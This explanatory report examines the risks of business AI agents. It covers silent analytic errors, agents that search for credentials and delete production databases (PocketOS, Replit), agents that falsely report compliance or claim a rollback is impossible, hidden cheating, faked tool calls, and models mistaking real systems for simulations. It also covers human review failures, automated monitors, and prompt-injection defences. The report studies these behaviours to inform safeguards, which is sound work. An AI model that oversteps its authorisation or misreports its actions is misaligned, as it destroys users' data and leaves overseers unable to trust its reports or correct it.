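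AgentOnto provides the best evidence for enforcement because the model received the same definitions in both conditions. With the definitions as text, 50.9% of the returned figures were silent errors. When the system had to build a plan from the definitions, check the plan against them and then translate it into SQL, the rate fell to 5.5%.

Checks help less when the analysis is more open-ended. *Fail Loudly* (2026) tested a system with checks such as one that blocks the agent from combining two datasets until it specifies how their rows correspond. On 1,054 data analysis tasks, the system made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for an earlier agent, so more than a quarter of the tasks still ended in one. This team was also testing its own system.

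### What the checks cost and what they miss

Running the checks adds fairly little overhead. Pillai's system took about 30% longer per question than a model with no definitions and used about five times as many tokens, mostly because the definitions lengthened the input. Storing the fixed part of the input between questions should reduce the overhead from the extra tokens.

Writing and maintaining the definitions is probably the larger expense. Departments have to agree on what revenue means, and someone has to update the definition when the business changes. Test questions also take work. At Thumbtack, a data scientist needed a few hours to write and review one reference answer, which included the approved sources and method as well as the number. Including the sources and method proved useful in one run, when the agent used the wrong table but its revenue figures were still within about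 0.3% of the reference. The next quarter's figures might not have been so close.

Automating the work of building definitions reduces accuracy. AgentOnto handled 93.6% of the development-statistics requests correctly with a fixed set of definitions, but 79.1% when it had to build them itself from documents and examples.

A strict system also leaves questions unanswered. QueryProof answered only 24 of the 40 answerable questions, all correctly. It declined 12 and asked for unnecessary clarification on four. That may be a good tradeoff for a regulatory report, but a manager exploring sales trends would soon go back to asking an analyst.

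A figure can pass the checks and still be wrong. During QueryProof's development, 14 of 86 answers that passed were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a second set. Pillai's checks prevented every missing filter on all four models tested, including the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B, but Llama still got only 25% of the figures right on a deliberately difficult set of questions.

Enforcement is hardest when nobody has defined the figure. Pillai asked for a year-over-year change in complaints, which had no approved formula. Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to decline, but it invented a formula in all three runs. A check can compare a query with a definition, but here the model first had to recognise that no definition applied. Definitions also would not have revealed the service credit promised on a phone call. If an approved definition is wrong, every employee who uses it will get the same wrong number.

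A company can start by defining only the figures it uses to set prices, ban accounts, review access or report to regulators, and allow the assistant to report those only through an approved definition. For other questions, the assistant can show the query, dates and filters next to the answer and label the figure as unapproved.

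## Agents that exceed their task in internal automation

An internal automation agent acts on its own output, so its mistakes can delete files or change live systems before anyone reviews them, whereas a wrong figure from an analytics assistant does no damage until someone acts on it. A company that gives an agent this kind of access is relying on it to do only the task it was given.

### What happens when a step fails

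Suppose a script copies a database to a backup server every night, and one night the server rejects the script's password. The script stops with an error message because its author wrote no instructions for this case. An engineer finds the message in the morning.

An agent with the same job receives the error message as more text in its input, and its model's training makes it likely to keep trying. The agent may try another password, search the computer for a file that contains one, or delete the database and create a new one. Any of these will go ahead if the credentials allow it. This persistence is also why agents are useful, since a script would need a person's help every time someone renamed a file.

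An agent can use any credentials it finds. Engineers' computers often hold passwords and access tokens (strings that identify a program to an online service) in configuration files, and an agent that can run commands can usually read those files. Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes one case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and another in which an agent tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these cases to "overeager" models that took initiative the user did not intend. A summary by gu-log (2026) describes a further case, in which an agent encountered a login error and searched configuration files for other tokens until a safety check blocked it.

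*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents break a company's rules to finish a job. In each of its 97 scenarios, set in seven fictional organisations, the agent could not fully complete the task without breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacked a second signature. The best permitted outcome was to do part of the work, stop and report. Twelve open models attempted the tasks with and without pressure to persist, which consisted of instructions to see the task through and up to six automatic reminders.

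| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of cases where an agent under pressure violated a rule in the company's documents, the rule's text had appeared in the agent's input before it first used a work tool. The most common violation was using an emergency option that the documents reserved for other situations. In one run, Gemma 4 12B noted that such an option was for re-sending payments a bank had returned, then used it to release a payment that was still waiting for a signature.

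The rates behind these averages vary widely between models. When the rule was in a document and the models were under pressure to persist, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and their rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish without breaking a rule.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 harmless tasks that they could complete properly. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains the only copy of some production credentials. Three of four coding agents deleted that file along with the rubbish. Across about 7,500 runs, three products that let agents act freely by default went beyond the task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for Claude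 Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, so a company can't judge this risk from the model alone.

Some prompts stated what the user had authorised. When Qu and colleagues removed that statement, the rate at which Claude Code exceeded its task rose from 0% to 17.1% on matched tasks. Stating the limits therefore helps a great deal, as it did for Lee and colleagues, but an agent can still break a rule in its prompt, and the user has to think of the rule first. Everyday rates are probably lower, because Qu and colleagues kept only tasks that could separate cautious agents from careless ones.

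### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The founder described the deletion the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, later gave its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Together they give this sequence:

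1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It met a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The token gave access to everything in the Railway account, which PocketOS had not realised.
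5. The agent used it to send one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The API obeyed at once, without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database. Nine seconds later it was gone, and the recent backups had disappeared with it.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

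Crane believed that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. He quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Information Age reports that Railway recovered the database and that Crane later confirmed the more recent data was back.

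### Who was responsible

Four parties contributed to the loss:

| Party | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The model | Searched for a token and deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete |
| Cursor, the coding tool | Advertised guardrails against commands that destroy production systems, but did not stop this one |
| Railway, the cloud provider | Made it easy to create a token with too much access, and deleted at once through the API although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo |
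| PocketOS, the company | Left the token where the agent could read it, and kept no recent backup outside Railway |

Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. PocketOS had paid for a leading model, written explicit safety rules and chosen a widely marketed tool, as he says vendors tell developers to do. He argues that a system prompt is only advisory, and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system. When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, he replied that the company hadn't given it the access and that the agent had found it.

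The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, agrees that Railway should offer narrower tokens and should not delete backups along with a volume. It also blames PocketOS for the loss, because the company left a token unsecured, did not act on the documentation and relied on one provider for both hosting and backups. It is sceptical of Crane's demand for a confirmation step, since most cloud providers carry out any API request with valid credentials.

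Crane's reply describes the event accurately but is a weak defence, because an agent that can run commands on a computer in effect has every credential it can read there, whether or not anyone meant to provide it. Crane was also wrong that every Railway token has unlimited access. Abdelwahab lists tokens with narrower access, though he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious.

But a narrower token might not have saved the database. The Daily WTF tried the token page and found that even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment. If PocketOS needed a token to change domains in production, that token could also have deleted the production volume. Railway's main fix was to delay deletions through the API by 48 hours, like those on the dashboard. This is more useful than better labels would be, because it would have let PocketOS undo the deletion. The delay would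 not help if an agent logged in to the database directly and erased its contents.

Cursor's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. The Daily WTF interprets Cursor's documentation as promising human approval only for actions by outside tools that the customer hasn't approved in advance. It assumes PocketOS had turned this protection off. But the agent sent its request as a shell command (one typed to the operating system), and the passage Crane quotes also mentions shell commands. Neither account establishes which settings PocketOS was using.

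### Two other failures

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the coding platform Replit when its agent deleted a live database, using access it already had. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the freeze did not block the agent's commands.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent in development had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases. PocketOS already had separate environments, but the token the agent found worked in both. Separate environments protect production only if the agent cannot reach credentials or any other means of crossing between them.

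An agent can also cause a security problem just by reading a file. In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* described an engineer who asked a coding assistant to review proposed code changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to get one access token from a configuration file, which also contained production passwords and a login token for the personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents were sent to the outside company that ran the model.

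One new copy of the project lacked that file, so the assistant listed every environment variable on the computer (shared program settings that often include passwords), which exposed more credentials. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. The security vendor NordLayer supplied this case from its own monitoring tool, and TechRadar does not report that anyone misused the credentials.

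The people who wrote the project's instructions and put all the passwords in one file bear much of the blame for the first part of this case. But the agent listed every variable to work around a missing file, much as the PocketOS agent searched for a token. Other agents have made similar mistakes in tests. In *SNARE* (2026), four combinations of agent and model all leaked production credentials during a harmless database migration, though they could have referred to the credentials by name without exposing their values.

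### Why a confession is not a log

Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had carried out the deletion. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The model produced that reply as it produces any other text, by predicting a plausible answer from its input, which contained the safety rules, the earlier commands and their results, and Crane's question. It could list the rules correctly because they were in that input. It had no stored record of the calculations that led to the deletion. "I guessed" may also be correct, but a model would probably give that sort of explanation whatever had caused the command.

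Asking a chatbot to explain a mistake can prompt an apology even if it made no mistake. In an AI Weirdness blog post about ChatGPT's readiness to apologise, the writer asked it to account for advice it had never given, to hire a giraffe as chief executive. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, The Verge warns readers to treat some details of the PocketOS story with caution because they came from the chatbot.

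A log differs from the confession because ordinary software records each tool call as it happens. PocketOS could use a log to check parts of the confession, such as the agent's statement that it had not read Railway's documentation before the deletion. A log can't confirm what the agent assumed. Any reasoning the model wrote before the command is better evidence of its assumptions than an answer to a later question, although models don't always write down what affects their output.

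The Replit agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback worked. He could have checked the agent's claim in Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes as saying that rollbacks included database changes. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged it. A user who believed such a claim might give up on recoverable data.

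### How accurately agents report their own work

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 partly because of how it reported its work. The company's head of safety systems said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization, and how it communicates back to the user". *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) quotes this remark and also cites OpenAI's report that a preview of GPT-5.6 cleaned up virtual machines the user had not named and marked an unverified equation as verified.

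Fayyazi and colleagues tested four open models on pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as whether the owner had approved an action. After reading that the action was not authorised, the models took it anyway in 2% to 13% of runs. A separate model then compared each agent's final report with a log of its actions. Lee and colleagues' study covered the same four models and also sorted reports after violations:

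| Model | False reports, Fayyazi and colleagues | False claims of compliance, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 71% | 12 of 19 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 9 of 20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5% | 12 of 20 |

Only Muse did badly in both studies. Gemma looked the most honest in one study and among the least honest in the other, while Qwen did much better in the second. The studies defined a false report differently, and Lee and colleagues examined only a few runs, all cases where the model broke the rule only under pressure. A company therefore can't take a model's honesty in one kind of work as evidence of its honesty in another.

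A model that commits fewer violations can still misreport more of them. In Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, Gemma took the unauthorised action in 13% of runs and Muse in 3%. But Muse misreported a much larger share of its violations, so it had about three times as many hidden ones, roughly 2% of runs compared with 0.7%.

Some agents asked for permission after they had acted, as if the action were still pending. When the approver refused, the agents reported that they had been unable to do it. The approver would then believe that the refusal had prevented something that had already happened. Reports were false in 70% of the cases with such a late request and in 8% of the others. Muse accounts for much of this gap, since it often made late requests and reported falsely about 70% of the time with or without one. After adjusting for model and task, false reports were still 2.8 times as likely after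 a late request.

Showing the agents an accurate log before they wrote their reports made little difference. In cases with a late request, the share of false reports fell from 80% to 71%, so poor memory probably doesn't explain most of the false reports.

Reports can also mislead without an outright false statement. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied coding agents that cheated, for example by writing special cases into a program instead of following its specification. In 34% of the cheating runs, the agent called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in its reasoning. In many reports to the user, the agent disclosed part of the cheating in neutral terms, such as "a compatibility value", without admitting that the program broke the specification.

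Asking a model how it usually behaves is no more dependable. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with how they behaved on everyday tasks. The models said in 96.4% of answers that they openly admit mistakes when correcting them, but did so in only 22.9% of observed cases. They had been told to describe their typical behaviour, not ideal behaviour.

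Logs are better evidence than an agent's own reports only if the agent can't alter them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites an investigation of a 2026 incident in which about 7% of transcripts contained faked tool calls. The service that receives each command should therefore record it in storage that the agent's credentials can't access.

### When the model is wrong about where it is

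An agent forms its understanding of its environment from text in its input, and it may act quickly on a mistaken understanding. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the agent was rebuilding a test copy of a project, found that the existing script could not refresh the copy, and wrote its own cleanup script instead.

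According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. The script followed the links and deleted the files it found, along with the stored history that could have restored them. Ten other repair jobs had gone smoothly. The account comes from a single Reddit post that has since been deleted.

A Russian report, Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame,' an AI said of its mistake"), describes a simpler mix-up. Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and backups restored only part of the data.

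Telling a model what environment it is in does not solve this, because the statement may be wrong. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models tended to dismiss or misread signs that the systems were real.

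In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In a replay, somewhat clearer evidence did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

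Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The company, which had the full transcripts, now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

These were security tests with some safeguards off, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and newer models about 30%. But the underlying mistake can occur in any company that tells an agent it is working in a test environment. If the test credentials also give access to production, the only remaining protection is the model's ability to detect that something is wrong.

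### How often agents cause incidents

Public records show that these incidents happen regularly, but not how often they happen per task. The largest collection is *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public reports dated from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with a model and reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

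Deletion was the most common kind of direct damage, with 65 cases. The collection also lists 30 service disruptions, 23 silent errors and 19 financial losses. These counts are rough. The three main categories add up to 218, not 188, and some cases, such as robotaxis that stopped in traffic, have little to do with office automation.

The collection contains only 27 cases from January to November 2025, but the number rises sharply from December. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more incidents even if agents were becoming safer, and press interest may also have led more people to report them. The collection may still undercount incidents, because companies have little reason to publicise a leaked password that they replaced quietly.

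Individual entries can also be wrong or disputed. Halamish and Tokarev state that PocketOS permanently lost some data, but Railway recovered the data. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also records significant data loss without mentioning the recovery. The Cyera collection attributes a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business to an AI agent that deleted and recreated part of a system, but Amazon blamed human error, according to Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions*.

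Surveys give much higher figures, which vendors stand to gain from. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 445 respondents, 53% of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Claw Times notes that Zenity, which sells software for controlling agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions.

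In another industry survey, 88% of organizations reported confirmed or suspected incidents, according to Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The inclusion of suspected incidents may explain much of the difference between the two surveys. In either survey, a company with one harmless overreach would count the same as a company that lost its database.

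In Anthropic's review, the number of break-ins found depended on the search. The first scan covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. After finding the fourth, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low rate, because many of those transcripts probably came from settings where the model could not reach a real system.

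A company can measure how often its agents exceed their tasks by comparing the commands the agents ran with the tasks its staff assigned. It needs a record of both, and someone has to decide which commands each task justified.

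## What human reviewers catch and miss

Many companies have someone approve an agent's commands or read a model's report before anyone uses it. A reviewer has to notice an error to stop it, and in experiments people often don't, so review does not make the model's errors harmless, though companies may assume it does.

### Why people accept wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by paying a refund because the assistant recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, for example by closing only the accounts on the assistant's incomplete list of former staff.

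One explanation for reviewers' over-reliance is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that traced over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military to how people divide their attention. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that over-reliance also appears when people have only one task, possibly because the output is hard to check. Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes over-reliance worse.

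Even a small amount of extra work can discourage people from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Fluent writing may add to the problem. A manager reading a junior colleague's report can treat clumsy sentences and gaps in the argument as signs of weak work. A language model writes smoothly whether its analysis is right or wrong, so the manager can't rely on those signs. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* notes the paradox that readers can reliably avoid being misled only if they already know the answer. There is less evidence for the effect of fluency than for automation bias in general. *Augmentation or erosion?*,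 a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the effect plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

Asking the model to explain itself does not reliably help reviewers catch its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. In a contract review, a link to the relevant clause makes the answer easier to check than three paragraphs on why the contract complies, which mostly give the reviewer more claims to take on trust.

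### How often people accept errors in experiments

Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI product but which the researchers had prepared. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

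| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the difference may come from the help that correct suggestions gave. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below the baseline.

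Training seems to offer some protection against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested doctors at two levels of radiology training on written breast imaging cases. The odds of this bias were about one-eleventh as high in the more advanced group. The study included only 20 doctors, so the true effect could be much smaller.

These experiments may exaggerate the problem in real workplaces. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The effect was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. Several of the studies that found it used online workers, who try to finish as many tasks as possible and have no stake in the answers.

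*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, also found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot. The researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help and could not tell them apart. This is good evidence that the doctors kept using their own judgement, but the trial did not measure how many errors they would have caught, because the researchers did not plant any.

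### Approval fatigue

Someone who approves the same kind of request all day may stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Claude Code can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

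A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

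Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code may do better. Low stakes don't explain the fall during a session, because the stakes were the same throughout. Fatigue is a likely cause, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic has an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most approval requests with its own automated check.

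Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Users are much more critical of plans than of individual commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole job. Some of them probably just prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors. It does suggest that people read a plan more closely than a command that comes after dozens of others.

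### What happens when volume rises

Suppose a model produces 2,000 outputs a month, 5% of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. The number of errors left is:

$$2{,}000 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.80) = 20$$

At two minutes per output, the review takes about 67 hours a month. If the company increases the volume tenfold without adding reviewers, the same 67 hours allow 12 seconds per output, and the catch rate will probably fall.

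| Outputs a month | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 80% | 20 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 80% | 200 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 50% | 500 |
| 20,000 | 5% | 13.6% | 864 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 50% | 100 |

The 50% rate is an illustration, while 13.6% is the rate for Anthropic's testers. In the last row, the company has switched to a model that makes one-fifth as many errors, but the reviewer misses five times as many errors as at the start.

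A more accurate model may make reviewers less alert. If 99 outputs in 100 are correct, a reviewer can approve everything and nearly always be right. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to notice, such as silent errors in an analytics report.

### Bad advice on a forum at Meta

In March 2026, an agent at Meta contributed to a data exposure by giving bad advice. According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, a software engineer used the in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

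A Meta engineer followed flawed advice from an AI agent. For over two hours, engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they weren't authorised to access, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

Meta confirmed the incident and stated that "no user data was mishandled". Opening the data to people who weren't entitled to see it was itself a breach of confidentiality, though Meta's statement may be true if nobody copied or misused the data.

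Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent did not need privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. Tighter limits on the agent's access to data would therefore not have prevented the exposure. Requiring human approval for each post would have given the first engineer a chance to stop the advice, although that engineer might have trusted it too. The colleague could have tried the change on a test system or asked someone who knew the affected system.

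Some engineers add an approval step for work that reaches other people. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai lets the automated check handle routine commands. When Claude reviews another person's code changes on Kai's behalf, Kai reads each review before it goes out.

### Invented references in a Deloitte report

In December 2024, an Australian government department hired Deloitte to examine a computer system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025.

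According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problems and alerted the media.

Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that it asked Deloitte for an urgent explanation on 22 August, after a journalist got in touch. The journalist had found that Deloitte's report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and used it to support a point about software design. According to the journalist, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

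Deloitte told another government department that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The client had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but says Deloitte never told it that AI had caused the errors. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

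The client demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. After an internal review directed by its chief risk officer, Deloitte corrected the citations and the case summary but stood by its findings and recommendations.

Staff at both organisations had a chance to find the errors before publication. Anyone, even without legal expertise, could have checked the books by searching for their titles in a library catalogue. Reviewers may have skipped this step because a detailed reference, with page numbers, looks like evidence that somebody has already read the source. Software can check whether a cited work exists, but someone still has to read the Carney article to discover that it is about something else.

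### A second model as reviewer

A company can also have one model check another's work. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, and blocks dangerous commands that the user has not authorised. Anthropic tested it on the same dangerous commands that it had shown to the 1,053 testers:

| Result | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Blocked by both the model and the tester | 137 |
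| Blocked only by the model | 800 |
| Blocked only by the tester | 6 |
| Blocked by neither | 110 |

The model blocked 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised this to only 89.6%, because the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the model missed.

The automated check did less well on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions themselves, so attentive users do catch mistakes of this kind.

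In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up some proposed code changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewing model because an agent could write a persuasive excuse for a bad command. In tests, the reviewing model was less accurate when it saw the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Models can also rely too much on other software. *Trusting the Tool* reports that models auditing code for security flaws defer, though unevenly, to conventional code scanners.

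Judging the quality of finished work is harder for a model than spotting a dangerous command. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that asks a model to choose between its own draft and an analyst's may therefore end up with the worse one.

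A model can also misread the evidence it produces. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models instead of a flaw in its setup. A reviewer would need to see the settings as well as the conclusions to catch this mistake.

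Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people and a model separately judged 60 test cases. The two people agreed on 83.3% of cases, and the model agreed with one of them on 80.0% and with the other on 73.3%. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.36 between the two people, 0.44 between the model and one person, and 0.15 between the model and the other. The model therefore agreed with one person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, but much less with the other person.

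The judge in that study came from the same model family as the system it was judging, so they may have shared some blind spots. A second reviewer adds less when it misses the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each catch 80 of 100 errors and their misses are unrelated, about 4 errors get past both, compared with 20 if they miss the same ones. A company can reduce the overlap by using a model from another provider, but models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

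### When review works

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its testers caught few dangerous commands. The advice is reasonable if such changes are rare. Someone who approves three production changes a day can investigate each one, but probably won't if they also have to approve 200 harmless file edits. A company should therefore choose what people review based on how much harm a mistake could do.

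The reviewer also needs evidence that did not come from the model. For a refund, the screen can show the price and earlier refunds directly from the order database. For a request to delete a storage volume, as in the PocketOS case, the cloud provider's records can show whether the volume holds production data. If the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, a mistake in the summary can mislead the reviewer.

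For important judgements, reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance on the model. It also takes longer, so it suits a large loan application better than a routine support reply.

Reviewers need enough time and the authority to refuse. If a manager judges them by how many requests they clear, they have a reason to approve doubtful ones. The software must also hold each command until the reviewer decides, so that a refusal stops the action. In tests by Fayyazi and colleagues, some agents asked for permission only after they had acted.

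A company can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors among the outputs that staff review, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If staff catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 69% for errors of that kind. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the model makes, because a reviewer who spots every misspelled name may still approve a refund to the wrong customer. The software must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss, so that none reach a customer or a live system.

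## System designs that do not depend on the model behaving well

A company can treat the model as an untrusted component, which may propose anything while ordinary code decides what happens.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this requirement with current models, so they propose agents that can do less.

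### Lowering privileges after the model reads outside text

Willison and Bista's rule, which David C recommends, gives a model only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing. Software can apply the rule in four steps:

1. It labels each piece of text with its author, such as the company, a logged-in employee or an outsider.
2. It keeps one label for the whole conversation and lowers it to match the least trusted author as soon as that author's text arrives.
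3. Before each tool call, it checks whether someone with that label may use the tool.
4. It keeps the label low until it starts a new conversation without the outsider's text.

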